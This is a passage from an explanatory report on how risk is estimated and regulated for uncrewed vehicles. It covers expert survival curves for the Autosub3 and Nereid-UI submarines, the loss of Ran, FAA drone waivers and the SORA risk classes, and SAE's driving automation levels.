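A survival curve gives the chance that the vehicle is still intact after a given distance. Medical statisticians use a common version, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, to follow patients, each of whom has either died or not at any given time. Autosub3 had survived all its faults, so Brito and colleagues changed the method to let each fault count as a partial death:

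S(r) = ∏ (1 − P(e_i)/n_i), taken over all faults i that occurred at distances up to r

Here S(r) is the chance of surviving r kilometres, P(e_i) is the experts' combined probability that fault i would have led to loss, and n_i is the number of records that extend at least as far as that fault. A record is either a fault or a mission that ended without one. At each fault, the survival chance drops by the fraction P(e_i)/n_i, and S(r) is the product of the fractions that remain.

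Suppose there are four records. The first is a fault at 5 kilometres, and experts put the probability that it would have led to the loss of the vehicle at 0.4. All four records extend at least that far, so the curve drops to 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.90. The second is a mission that ends without a fault at 20 kilometres, so the curve doesn't change. The third is a fault at 30 kilometres with a judged probability of 0.1. Only two records extend that far, so the curve drops to 0.90 × (1 − 0.1/2) = 0.855. The fourth is a faultless mission of 60 kilometres, so the curve stays at 0.855 up to that distance.

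For Autosub3 under an ice shelf, the optimistic experts' survival curve fell by about 0.10 in the first 30 kilometres and by only another 0.02 in the next 70. The vehicle therefore had a chance of about 0.9 of surviving one 60-kilometre mission, and about 0.9³ = 0.73 of surviving three. That implies a 0.27 chance of loss over three missions, close to the 0.26 that Brito and colleagues calculated for the smallest set of missions. The pessimists' model gave a 0.56 chance of loss for the same set.

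### Getting below the limit

| Missions under the ice shelf | Loss the director accepted | First estimate, optimists | First estimate, pessimists | Monitored distance chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of 60 km | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 28 km |
| Three of 60 km, with sea ice in front | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 33 km |
| Three of 60 km and three of 120 km | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 43 km |
| The same six, with sea ice in front | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 48 km |

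Even the optimists' estimates were more than double the director's limits, so the engineers redesigned an actuator that had failed on mission 402, and the analysts removed that mission's faults from the record. The actuator, a motor unit that moves one of the vehicle's control surfaces, had flooded and left the stern plane stuck. The optimists estimated an 89 percent chance of losing the vehicle if that fault occurred under an ice shelf.

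The other change was to monitor the vehicle over a set distance before each mission under the ice, in water where the ship could still recover it. Because the survival curve, S(x), is steepest at the start, many of the dangerous faults should appear during this stretch. A vehicle that has survived y kilometres has a probability of S(x)/S(y) of reaching x kilometres. On the optimists' curve, a vehicle that has survived 30 kilometres has about a 98 percent chance (0.88/0.90) of reaching 100.

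For the smallest set, Brito and colleagues calculated that 28 monitored kilometres would bring the estimated probability of loss to 0.10, exactly the director's limit. Monitoring 48 kilometres would have brought it to 0.035, but they considered the extra distance an unnecessary use of ship time. A stated limit can prevent excessive caution as well as recklessness, and it gives analysts a number to aim for.

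Several of the analysts' choices made the number easier to reach. They calculated the reduced risk from the optimists' model alone, and Brito and Chang confirm that this model informed the decision to deploy. They assumed that Autosub3 would first complete ten 5-kilometre runs without a fault. They also treated the repaired faults as permanently removed, although a new part can fail in new ways. In trials in March 2007, a new design of actuator motor and gearbox overheated and seized on its first use, and the vehicle spent most of that mission going round in circles. The analysts did keep that fault in the record. Readers can dispute each of these choices because the analysts wrote them all down.

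### A collision 55 kilometres in

There was no sea ice when the ship arrived at Pine Island Bay, so the team planned to run the smallest set of missions first and then the longer ones. After a test run, Autosub3 completed three missions of 60 kilometres each under the glacier. On the next, mission 431, its collision avoidance failed about 55 kilometres in and it hit the ice. The collision damaged its nose and some of its instruments, but it still returned to the meeting point in open water. The record used for the risk model came from open water, so it contained no fault of this kind.

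The same mission had discovered a ridge about 300 metres high across the cavity, and Jenkins asked for two more missions to survey it. The team could easily repair the damage, but first had to decide whether to risk the vehicle again. Three of the centre's own experts, rather than independent ones, assessed the collision and estimated a probability of 0.58 that it would have led to loss. With this fault and the latest missions added, the model gave a risk of loss of about 5 percent for each further mission and 9 percent for the two together. The director authorised both missions.

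The published 5 percent risk of loss per mission is probably too low. Brito and Griffiths calculated it with a Weibull distribution, in which the probability of surviving to r kilometres is S(r) = exp(−(r/3055)^0.5716). They assumed a monitored distance of 48 kilometres and 100 kilometres under the ice. If these distances are separate, the vehicle travels 148 kilometres, and S(148)/S(48) is 0.92, which means an 8 percent risk of loss per mission and about 15 percent over the two. The distribution gives 5 percent only if the 100 kilometres include the 48. Autosub3 actually travelled 157 and 167 kilometres on the two missions.

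The estimate of 0.10 from before the campaign seems to contain the same double counting. Otherwise, 20 more kilometres of monitoring could hardly have cut it by two-thirds, to 0.035. Without the double counting, the earlier estimate would have been around 0.15, and the smallest set of missions would have needed a longer monitored stretch to meet the director's limit.

Both extra missions succeeded, and Autosub3 returned after covering 510 kilometres under the ice. Six missions under the glacier without a loss put the upper bound on the probability of loss at 39 percent per mission, at 95 percent confidence. The campaign therefore provides little evidence about whether the optimists were right, and the collision suggests that the team was partly lucky.

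It is also hard to know how much the process helped. The engineers would probably have fixed a flooded actuator anyway, but the monitored distances came directly from the survival curve. Griffiths alone had estimated the probability of loss for the smallest set at 0.33 to 0.48, and the panel widened that range to 0.26 to 0.56. The wider range was useful because it showed how much the estimate depended on whom the centre asked.

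Incentives may explain some of the choices. Brito and Griffiths present their risk assessment as a way to argue for a mission, though they note that people usually see such assessments as a way to stop one. Both worked for the centre that owned the vehicle and ran the campaign. But the centre would also have borne the loss, so it had good reason to be careful.

According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme does not certify crewed submarines on the basis of probability estimates, because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead show that the hull will stay watertight and that the submarine can recover from flooding. This makes sense when a loss would kill the crew. For the uncrewed Autosub3, the most relevant evidence could come only from missions under the ice, so a rule that required proof first might have prevented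 those missions.

### Testing the experts on Nereid-UI

Nereid-UI, a vehicle from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in the United States, offered a chance to compare experts' predictions with results. It can work on a thin fibre-optic cable or on its own. When five experts met to assess it in June 2012, it had no operating record, so they judged the design. They estimated the likelihood of 113 ways it could fail while travelling under ice, and a fault tree, which maps how individual failures combine, was used to turn these estimates into one probability. For a 20-hour mission, the chance of losing the vehicle was 0.55 based on the optimists' median answers and 0.91 based on the pessimists'.

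Nereid-UI then made 16 dives between 2014 and 2016, none longer than 12 hours. Brito and Chang therefore converted the 20-hour predictions to a typical dive length of five hours. If the failure rate is constant, surviving 20 hours means surviving four five-hour stretches, so the chance of surviving one stretch is the fourth root of the 20-hour chance. The optimists' survival chance of 0.4503 becomes 0.4503^(1/4) = 0.82, and the pessimists' 0.0903 becomes 0.55. Over 16 missions, the optimists would therefore expect about 13 successes and the pessimists about nine.

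Brito and Chang conclude that the pessimists predicted better and that decisions on early missions in extreme environments should rest on pessimistic estimates. But they report 15 successes in 16 missions, which is closer to the optimists' prediction of 13 than to the pessimists' nine. They compared the predictions with six successes instead, a figure that is not a count of successful missions. They got it by multiplying 16 by 0.38, the probability of exactly 15 successes in 16 missions when the true success rate is 15/16.

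With the real count of 15, their chi-squared test, which measures how far results depart from a prediction, gives 1.6 for the optimists' model and 9.1 for the pessimists'. Any value above 3.84 is significant, so the test rejects only the pessimists' model.

They also seem to have changed what counts as a failure. In the slides for the study, Brito and Chang define failure as loss of the vehicle, which is what the experts' estimates are about. The one unsuccessful mission was apparently a dive that the team aborted because of a software configuration error. The vehicle dived again a few months later, so Nereid-UI had no failures by the experts' definition.

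The 16 dives ended without a loss, but they prove little because they lasted only about 55 hours in all. If the failure rate is constant, a vehicle would survive 55 hours 11 percent of the time under the optimists' model and about 0.1 percent of the time under the pessimists', so the record counts heavily against the pessimists. But even with no losses, the upper bound on the probability of loss in a 20-hour mission is still 67 percent. The record therefore cannot rule out the optimists' estimate of 55 percent or show that the vehicle is safe. The dives also differed from the under-ice travel that the experts had judged, and four of them were half-hour tests of launch and recovery.

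### The loss of Ran

A long record of success does not remove the risk either. Ran, the University of Gothenburg's 7.5-metre submarine, covered more than 1,000 kilometres under the Dotson Ice Shelf in nearly a month (Kowal, 2026, *Robot zniknął bez śladu pod lodem Antarktydy. Wcześniej odkrył tam nieznane struktury*). Two years later, in early 2024, it went back under the same shelf on the last planned mission of an expedition and did not reach the meeting point. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, to which Ran's team belonged, reports that searches with acoustic instruments, a helicopter and drones found nothing.

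Anna Wåhlin, who led the expedition, said the team had known that they could lose Ran. In the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*, she calls the loss "a better end than it gathering dust in a garage". On that view, the team accepted the risk to get data that nobody could collect more safely, so the loss doesn't show that they underestimated it. But nobody can check the phrase "high risks" against a record of missions as they could a figure of 10 percent.

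Ran's insurance paid only part of the price of a new vehicle, because insurers cover what the old one was still worth. A donation from the Voice of the Ocean Foundation helped pay for the replacement. Who pays for a loss can affect a risk limit like the one for Autosub3, because an owner who calculates acceptable risk from financial losses can accept more when someone else pays. Insurers have an interest in preventing this, and Griffiths and Trembanis report that some insurers suggested sharing the risk with owners during launch and recovery, when accidents are common.

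The replacement, Ran II, has better navigation and more robust decision support for emergencies. Evertiq's *Ny undervattensrobot ska kartlägga Antarktis glaciärer* (November 2026) reported that the university had acquired it and would use it to study Antarctica's floating glaciers.

Researchers have extended the risk models. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* adapts the Autosub3 judgements to sea-ice conditions that the experts had not considered. The chance of recovering a vehicle there depends on how well the ship can break ice, but ships have no universal set of ice classes, so the model uses a Russian one. *Fuzzy system dynamics risk analysis (FuSDRA) of autonomous underwater vehicle operations* (Loh, Brito and colleagues, 2023) adds organisational and human influences, which the inquiry into Autosub2 had already found important. *A Bayesian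 Approach to Supervisory Risk Control of AUVs* has the vehicle do part of the assessment. The vehicle updates its risk estimate as it follows the underside of the ice and changes its behaviour to keep the risk within a limit.

More recent work on route planning still needs an estimate of the chance of loss. In *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026), a simulated underwater robot collects data and must transmit it before being destroyed. The planner takes the chance of destruction as given, and it is the same at every step, whatever the robot does. For a real vehicle under an ice shelf, someone would have to estimate that chance, and the eight experts' average estimates for Autosub3 differed by a factor of more than five.

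## Drones flown out of the pilot's sight: case-by-case permission and graded risk classes

A drone can fall on strangers or hit an aircraft with people on board, so a regulator decides how much risk to accept. In the United States, this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The director of a research centre can make that decision for a submarine sent under the ice, because the centre is mainly risking its own property. The most disputed drone flights are those beyond visual line of sight, in which the pilot can no longer see the drone. The drone may follow a programmed route to deliver medicine or inspect a power line while the pilot watches a screen and steps in if something goes wrong.

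Regulators developed aviation rules around aircraft with people aboard. The National Academies' *Assessing the Risks of Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) points out that they traditionally measured risk by the probability that a passenger would die, which means little for an aircraft that carries nobody. According to its fourth chapter, *Evolving the Decision-Making Paradigm*, US officials who first planned for drones in the early 2000s expected them to resemble crewed aircraft in size and flight. Most of the drones that people later bought were far smaller.

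Equipment designed for crewed aircraft can also be wrong for drones. Crewed aircraft in busy airspace generally have to carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts their position. The FAA generally bars small drones from using it because so many new signals could saturate the frequency and make it less reliable, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. A helicopter pilot with an ADS-B receiver therefore sees other helicopters on the display but not small drones.

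### Permission for one operation at a time

At first, the FAA let companies fly drones by exempting them from rules written for other aircraft. It had approved more than 5,500 commercial drones in this way by the time of *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), an audit by the Transportation Department's Inspector General. In June 2016, the FAA published Part 107, a general rule for drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms) that requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight and give way to all other aircraft. Anyone who wants to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight has to apply for a waiver and explain how they will detect and avoid other aircraft.

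A waiver can be very narrow. According to the FAA, the Kansas utility Evergy received one in July 2022 that covered the whole state, but only above the land along its own transmission lines, below 300 feet and in sparsely populated areas. A company with a similar drone and a different route would have to justify its own waiver.

A 2018 Inspector General report, *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes*, found that the FAA had refused 73 percent of requests for operations such as flying over people or beyond the pilot's sight. Most early approvals were for night flights, which are simpler. In *Part 107 Waivers*, the training company Pilot Institute counted about 3,600 waivers by January 2020, more than 95 percent of them for flying at night. The FAA has since adopted a general rule that allows night flights without a waiver if the drone carries suitable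 lights, so it no longer has to decide thousands of these requests individually.

Waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight remained scarce for longer. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) summarises a later audit that counted 190 such waivers, held by 134 operators, by October 2024. By December 2025, the FAA had approved more than 1,000, according to GAO. Part 107 had not changed in a way that explains the rise, so it must have come from more applications, better ones or more willing reviewers, though the totals do not show which.

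Drones fly unwatched less often than these approvals suggest. In the FAA's BEYOND programme, companies and public bodies made more than 44,000 flights beyond the pilot's sight, but McNabb reports that fewer than 763 of them, about 2 percent, took place without a visual observer, a person on the ground who watches the drone or the sky around it. Paying observers along a delivery route removes much of the saving that makes the drone attractive. Because nearly all the flights had observers, they also produced little evidence about what happens without one.

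### The charge of excessive caution

Congress ordered the National Academies' study in 2016, and the FAA paid for it (Werfelman 2018, *‘Overly Conservative’*). The study's committee concluded that the FAA "tends to overestimate the severity and likelihood" of the dangers from drones (quoted in Dooley 2018, *Federal Aviation Administration drone rules 'overly strict,' new report says*).

The committee thought that the FAA was holding drones to the near-zero tolerance for risk that had made airliners safe, although drones pose much less danger. It proposed asking instead whether drones can be as safe as other everyday risks. For example, it noted that people still fly aircraft even though birds sometimes bring them down.

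The National Academies also wanted the FAA to count the risks that drones remove. A technician who inspects a mobile-phone mast with a drone does not have to climb it. If the FAA looks only at the chance that the drone hits an aircraft, it may refuse a flight that would reduce total deaths. The Academies therefore recommended allowing operations that add some risk in the air if they reduce risk to society overall.

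The committee argued that the FAA kept asking for more data to resolve each uncertainty, but applicants could only get those data by flying, which required the FAA's approval. "Uncertain risk does not equate to high risk," the committee wrote. It proposed approving flights with restrictions, collecting data and then loosening or tightening the restrictions. The Autosub3 team did something similar when it monitored the vehicle in open water before sending it under the ice.

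The committee attributed the problem to a lack of standards and to staff incentives. The FAA's method relied on reviewers' qualitative judgements, so its results were neither repeatable nor predictable. Staff could also conclude that approving a new risk, even one within established limits, would endanger their careers. The committee asked for quantitative performance standards within two years and rules that would make most waivers unnecessary within three. It also wanted any official who voted "No" to explain how the vote could become a "Yes".

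This is a persuasive account of how an agency could become too cautious, but it is weaker evidence that the FAA had overestimated the risk. The committee relied heavily on accounts from FAA staff and the drone industry, and complained that it had little data. The comparison with birds is also of limited help, because drones add to the danger birds already pose, and regulators can restrict only the drones.

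The FAA accepted much of the criticism of its procedures. It agreed fully with seven of the Inspector General's eight recommendations and partly with the other. GAO (2018) found that the agency had fully followed only two of five risk-management principles in selected work on small drones, and the FAA agreed to introduce a check. After a review by a group of the FAA's drone advisers, the agency also promised faster renewals, simpler applications and more helpful replies to rejected applicants, according to GPS World.

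But the FAA put much of the blame for refusals on applicants. According to its *Waiver Trend Analysis*, many applications were two sentences long or shorter and did not contain enough information to assess the risk. An official who refuses such an application has not necessarily overestimated the risk, because the applicant has provided no description of capabilities to judge.

Applicants had trouble finding out what the FAA wanted. The Inspector General found that the agency struggled to explain its refusals, and in 2023 GAO still found no guidance that clearly explained how the agency reviewed requests. A lack of agreed requirements for evidence therefore explains the 73 percent refusal rate at least as well as excessive fear does. Refusals may not have prevented the flights, since the Inspector General warned that slow and unclear decisions could lead operators to fly without permission.

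### Sorting flights by risk

Regulators in Europe and elsewhere tried to solve this problem with a common procedure, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, developed it with drone companies such as Wing, Zipline and DJI. The European Union's aviation safety agency includes SORA in its guidance on how operators should assess risk (EASA, 2025).

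JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (version 2.5, 2024) starts from a stated level of acceptable risk. Drones should kill fewer than one uninvolved person on the ground per million flight hours. They should collide with crewed aircraft less than once in ten million flight hours where pilots are mostly responsible for keeping apart, and less than once in a billion where air traffic controllers separate the aircraft. JARUS chose these figures so that drones would endanger bystanders no more than crewed aviation does.

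Suppose a hospital wants to send medicine to a village clinic with a winged drone that is 2.5 metres across and can reach 30 metres a second. The hospital first describes the flight by drawing the corridor in which the drone will normally fly, a margin around the corridor for recovering from problems, and a buffer on the ground where the drone should come down if recovery fails. A simple rule is to make the buffer as wide as the drone's flying height.

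The hospital then looks up the ground risk class. The drone fits the column for aircraft up to 3 metres across that fly at up to 35 metres a second. The most densely populated part of the route decides the class, and the village has 400 people per square kilometre, so the flight starts in class 5. The farmland along most of the route has fewer than 50 people per square kilometre and would be class 4 on its own. Each further class in this column stands for about ten times as many people per square kilometre.

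Next, the hospital can claim reductions. If the drone is unlikely to break through the roof of a house, people indoors have some protection, which lowers the class by one, to 4. A parachute can lower it by one or two more. Because one class represents roughly a factor of ten, each one-class reduction has to remove about 90 percent of the remaining risk.

The size of a reduction depends on how well the measure works and how good the evidence is. JARUS calls the combination "robustness" and sets it at the lower of the two levels. At the low level of evidence, the applicant only has to declare that the measure works. The medium level usually requires tests or operating data, and the high level requires a competent third party to verify the result. The hospital gets no reduction for a parachute backed only by its own declaration.

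The air risk class runs from a, where crewed aircraft rarely fly, to d, where encounters are most likely. It depends on factors such as altitude, nearby airports and whether the land below is urban or rural. The hospital can lower its class by restricting where or when it flies. If its flight ends up in class b, where encounters are unlikely but possible, the drone needs a basic way of avoiding other aircraft, usually a rapid descent if it is flying below 500 feet.

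Ground class 4 and air class b together give a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) of III on a scale from I to VI. The higher the level, the greater the confidence with which the operator must show that the drone will stay under control. The hospital must also consider what happens if the drone escapes. It draws an area around the route as wide as the distance the drone could fly in three minutes, which is 5,400 metres at 30 metres per second. The lowest grade of containment is enough if that area averages fewer than 50,000 people per square kilometre and there is no outdoor gathering of more than 40,000 people within a kilometre of the flight.

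The SAIL determines how robustly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover areas such as maintenance, crew training and the radio link. At level III, one objective requires high robustness: the operator must define, test and follow proper procedures. Nine others require medium robustness and six require low. The hospital does not have to show that the drone's essential parts meet an airworthiness design standard, which is required only from level IV. Finally, the hospital assembles the evidence into a portfolio, or safety case, and submits it to the regulator.

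| Change to the hospital's flight | Initial ground class | Final ground class | Air class | SAIL | Objectives requiring high robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | b | III | 1 |
| Add a parachute with test evidence | 5 | 3 | b | II | 0 |
| No reduction for people being indoors | 5 | 5 | b | IV | 4 |
| Fly over a suburb of up to 5,000 people per km² | 6 | 5 | b or c | IV | 4 |
| Fly where encounters are more likely | 5 | 4 | c | IV | 4 |
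| Fly where encounters are most likely | 5 | 4 | d | VI | 17 |

An applicant can work out this table before buying a drone, which was impossible under the FAA's waivers. It shows that a tested parachute would save the hospital a good deal of paperwork for flights over the village but none for flights in air class d, which are all at level VI. Two regulators who follow the tables should also reach similar answers.

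Applicants and officials who use SORA may reach similar answers and still be wrong, because the 17 objectives represent "the collected experience of many experts" and the SAIL is not a measured failure rate. SORA therefore still depends on the kind of judgement that the Autosub3 panel had to make, but JARUS made many of those judgements once, in public, so that applicants and officials do not have to begin again each time. The classes are also coarse: if the village's population density rose from 490 to 510 people per square kilometre, the hospital's flight would move from level III to level IV, though the danger would hardly have changed.

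JARUS tries to make conservative assumptions, so SORA may overestimate the risk of some flights. Applicants can challenge a risk class with better population data or their own calculations. But they get no credit for lives the medicine saves, because SORA covers only harm to people on the ground and in other aircraft. So a regulator who follows SORA still doesn't make the comparison of total risks that the National Academies wanted.

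### How well a drone avoids other aircraft

Collision avoidance was an obvious candidate for a performance standard, since every operator who applied for a waiver had to address it. The cheapest method, which GAO found most waivers rely on, is to give the drone or its pilot an ADS-B receiver. One company told GAO that its drones can detect a broadcasting aircraft a few miles away, but a receiver cannot detect one that isn't broadcasting.

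Operators can add other sensors, but each has weaknesses. Aircraft and birds can look alike on camera, and microphones pick up wind and traffic. Ground radar works at night but is hard to move, so it limits the drone to one area. Extra equipment on board also makes the drone heavier and therefore more dangerous if it hits something.

ASTM International, which also publishes NIST's robot tests, set out how well the whole system must work in a standard called F3442. Its main measure is the risk ratio:

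risk ratio = chance of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ chance without it

A near mid-air collision here means that the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Engineers calculate the chance of one with and without the avoidance system, using the same large set of simulated encounters. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 encounters would end in a near collision if the drone flew on. With the system switched on, 150 of them still do, and the system steers the drone into 20 near collisions that would not otherwise have happened. The risk ratio is the chance with the system divided by the chance without it, which is 170/1,000 = 0.17.

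The standard allows a risk ratio of up to 0.18 against aircraft that broadcast their position and 0.30 against those that don't, so this system would pass against broadcasting aircraft. Like NIST's drone tests, F3442 doesn't prescribe a design, but unlike them it sets a pass mark.

The separate limits matter because an average can hide a serious gap. Suppose a drone has only an ADS-B receiver, so its risk ratio is 0.18 against aircraft that broadcast and 1 against silent ones, which it cannot detect. If one aircraft in five is silent, the overall ratio is 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.34, and more than half of the remaining risk comes from the silent aircraft. Adding a camera that achieves a ratio of 0.30 against silent aircraft would reduce the overall ratio to 0.20.

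A low risk ratio also doesn't guarantee few collisions. The ratio is the fraction of the collision risk that remains with the system in use, and the original risk depends on how often the drone meets other aircraft. The same system might be more than adequate over a Kansas power line but inadequate beside a busy heliport. Regulators therefore need something like SORA's air risk classes as well.

### A general rule in place of waivers

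In August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, that would replace most waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Operators would apply for a permit or, for larger and riskier operations, a certificate, and could then fly routinely within its terms. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet FAA-accepted industry standards, instead of putting each design through the certification that airliners undergo. A standard such as F3442 could become an accepted way to show that a drone avoids other aircraft. A companion rule, Part 146, would cover companies that provide services such as keeping drones apart.

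The FAA based part of its confidence in industry on a trial in North Texas, where several delivery companies share airspace and coordinate their flights through a common technical standard. GAO reports that the FAA concluded industry can effectively govern itself in many aspects of running such a system. The trial is useful evidence that the technology works, but companies hoping for a favourable rule had a strong reason to cooperate while the FAA was watching, and may have less reason later.

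Pilots of small crewed aircraft object most strongly to a change in who must give way. Under Part 107, drones must yield to all other aircraft. Under the proposed Part 108, a drone would still yield to an aircraft that broadcasts its position, but an aircraft that doesn't would often have to yield to the drone. Exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, flying in the busier classes of controlled airspace, or flying over the most densely populated areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

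A pilot has to know a drone is there to give way to it. Small drones are hard to see, and they don't appear on ADS-B displays. They broadcast an identification signal called Remote ID, but the FAA did not design it to warn pilots. One researcher told GAO that some beacons that meet the FAA's standard have only a fraction of the range of others. A pilot flying at 50 metres a second who first spots a hovering drone 400 metres ahead has eight seconds to recognise it and turn. The critics therefore have a strong case that the proposal underestimates the risk to aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

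Many pilots of these aircraft have practical reasons for not broadcasting. Gliders, balloons and ultralights may have no electrical system, and crop dusters often work at low altitudes where no transmitter is required. Some pilots also worry that officials would use the signal to enforce noise rules. An FAA advisory committee had already recommended in 2022 that non-broadcasting aircraft give way to drones. The FAA told GAO that this recommendation overlooked the aircraft's limitations, but it included a version of it in its own proposal.

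The agency's solution is a cheap portable transmitter that pilots could carry to keep their right of way. Tests in 2024 showed that the device's position in the cockpit, its orientation and the aircraft's construction can each weaken the signal, and that these losses can multiply. The FAA had earlier written a minimum standard for a simpler beacon, but the standard has been of little use because no manufacturer has produced such a beacon, partly because of the cost.

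The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not those aircraft broadcast their position. It also wants to keep the existing right-of-way rules, which are based on how easily each aircraft can manoeuvre. Drone companies reply that extra sensors add weight and work less reliably than ADS-B. Each side would like the other to pay for the equipment.

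The FAA reopened public comments on these points in January 2026 and sent a final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July. Congress had required publication by 7 December, but the rule was still under review the next morning, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. AUVSI, a trade association for makers and users of uncrewed vehicles, urged the government to publish it, while AOPA had asked for a revised proposal first. Until a final rule takes effect, operators need waivers or exemptions, more than eight years after the National Academies recommended making most of them unnecessary.

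### Too few data to settle the argument

Accident records could show whether the FAA was too cautious, but they are poor. Pilots and others reported more than 6,000 drone sightings between 2014 and 2018, many of them near airports or crewed aircraft. FAA officials could not verify that most of these sightings involved a small drone, according to GAO's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. A count of sightings may therefore exaggerate the danger, but it also omits drones that nobody noticed.

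In September 2017, a small drone hit a US Army helicopter near Staten Island, and in January 2025 another made a hole in the wing of a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. Both aircraft landed safely. Each drone's pilot had flown it out of sight without permission. The collisions therefore show that the danger is real, but they are weak evidence of the risk from operators who follow the conditions of a waiver.

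The record of approved flights is too short to show that they meet the limit JARUS set. The programmes that McNabb describes produced about 125,000 flights beyond the pilot's sight. If each lasted half an hour and none killed anyone on the ground, the upper bound on the death rate, at 95 percent confidence, would be one per 21,000 hours, almost fifty times JARUS's limit. Demonstrating that limit this way would take about three million hours without a death. At half an hour each, the flights without an observer would total less than 400 hours.

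Regulators can learn faster from crashes that hurt nobody. If one loss of control in a thousand would kill someone, JARUS's limit allows one loss of control per thousand hours, and 3,000 hours without one would be enough to show that a drone meets this limit. The one-in-a-thousand estimate would need its own evidence, but researchers can study falling drones without waiting for deaths.

This approach depends on collecting records of failures in one place. In 2018, the National Academies asked the FAA to agree with industry on a minimum set of safety data and to start collecting it centrally within a year. In 2025, the Inspector General found that the agency still did not combine data across its offices, McNabb reports. The available figures therefore cannot show whether the FAA overestimated the risk, but they support the National Academies committee's complaint that the agency had done too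 little to find out. The FAA has also stopped collecting data on the social and economic benefits of BEYOND flights. It would need that data to weigh the risks that drones add against those they remove.

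## Driver-assistance systems: product names, automation levels and what drivers believe

Drone operators need a regulator's approval before they fly out of sight, but drivers can switch on a driver-assistance system without asking anyone. These systems typically keep a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, while the driver remains responsible for everything else. Drivers can consult the product's name, the owner's manual and perhaps an automation level number, but not a safety case. Engineers have had a shared vocabulary for these systems since 2014, so cars are a good test of how much a shared vocabulary helps without a performance standard.

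### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

The vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts. Engineers usually call the document J3016. It sorts driving features into six levels according to how the person and the system divide the work.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system cannot cope | Where it works |
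|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
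| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

The most important boundary for a driver lies between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer, brake and accelerate for an hour without help, but the driver must watch for hazards that the system misses. At Level 3, the person can stop watching the road but must be ready to take over when the system alerts them or when a part such as the suspension obviously fails. At Level 4, the person can sleep, because the car brings itself to a safe stop if the motorway ends and nobody takes the wheel.

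These are the roles the designers intended, regardless of what people do. If the user of a Level 3 system falls asleep, the system is still Level 3 and that person is still supposed to take over.

### The other half of the description

An automation level defines how driving is divided between the driver and the system, but not the conditions in which the system can operate. SAE therefore holds that an accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 must also include its operating conditions. Level 4 shuttles have carried airport passengers for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers. A Level 3 car that has to handle mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build, despite its lower level.

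Tesla's Autopilot shows how much the operating conditions add to a description based on automation level. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, which steered and controlled speed while the driver watched the road. According to the owner's manual, it was for limited-access highways with clear lane markings and no cross traffic, and not for city streets, winding roads with sharp curves or weather with poor visibility. A drive along a country road with tractors pulling out of side turnings would fit the Level 2 description but not the conditions in the manual.

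Even the full description does not include how often the system fails to notice a hazard, so it is not yet a capability description. SAE says that J3016 imposes no requirements and implies no judgement of performance. It also says that no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, whereas a robot's result on NIST's staircase test depends on climbing the staircase.

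Two Level 2 systems can therefore differ greatly in safety, and the one that misses fewer hazards can be more dangerous. Suppose one system misses a hazard every 10,000 miles and its drivers catch 99 of every 100 misses, leaving one uncorrected miss per million miles. A second system misses a hazard only every 100,000 miles, but its drivers have grown so used to it that they catch only 80 of every 100 misses. That leaves one uncorrected miss per 500,000 miles, twice the rate of the first system.

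Critics of the levels object that people read them as a ranking of quality. SAE says the numbers are labels and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3 or Level 2. But because the numbers rise from "no" to "full" automation, they are easy to read as a ranking, and even safety specialists use them that way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, has for example described the systems on sale as "a far cry from Level 5 automation".

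J3016 began as a tool for specialists, but SAE also meant it for a wider audience. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report SAE published for the document's tenth anniversary, presents it as common terminology that first helped specialists learn from one another. One of J3016's guiding principles, however, is that it should be useful in "law, media, and public discourse", and SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019) presented a chart meant to simplify the levels for consumers. SAE therefore cannot blame misreadings entirely on the public, even if defenders reply that J3016 was a tool for engineers. J3016's international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is now due for revision.

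### What drivers infer from a name

Many drivers will learn a product's name before they learn its automation level. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes a telephone survey that IIHS commissioned in 2018 of 2,005 drivers chosen to represent the country. Each driver answered questions about two names, picked at random from five used for Level 2 systems, so about 800 people judged each name. The interviewers asked whether particular behaviours would be safe while using the technology, without mentioning the car brands or describing the systems.

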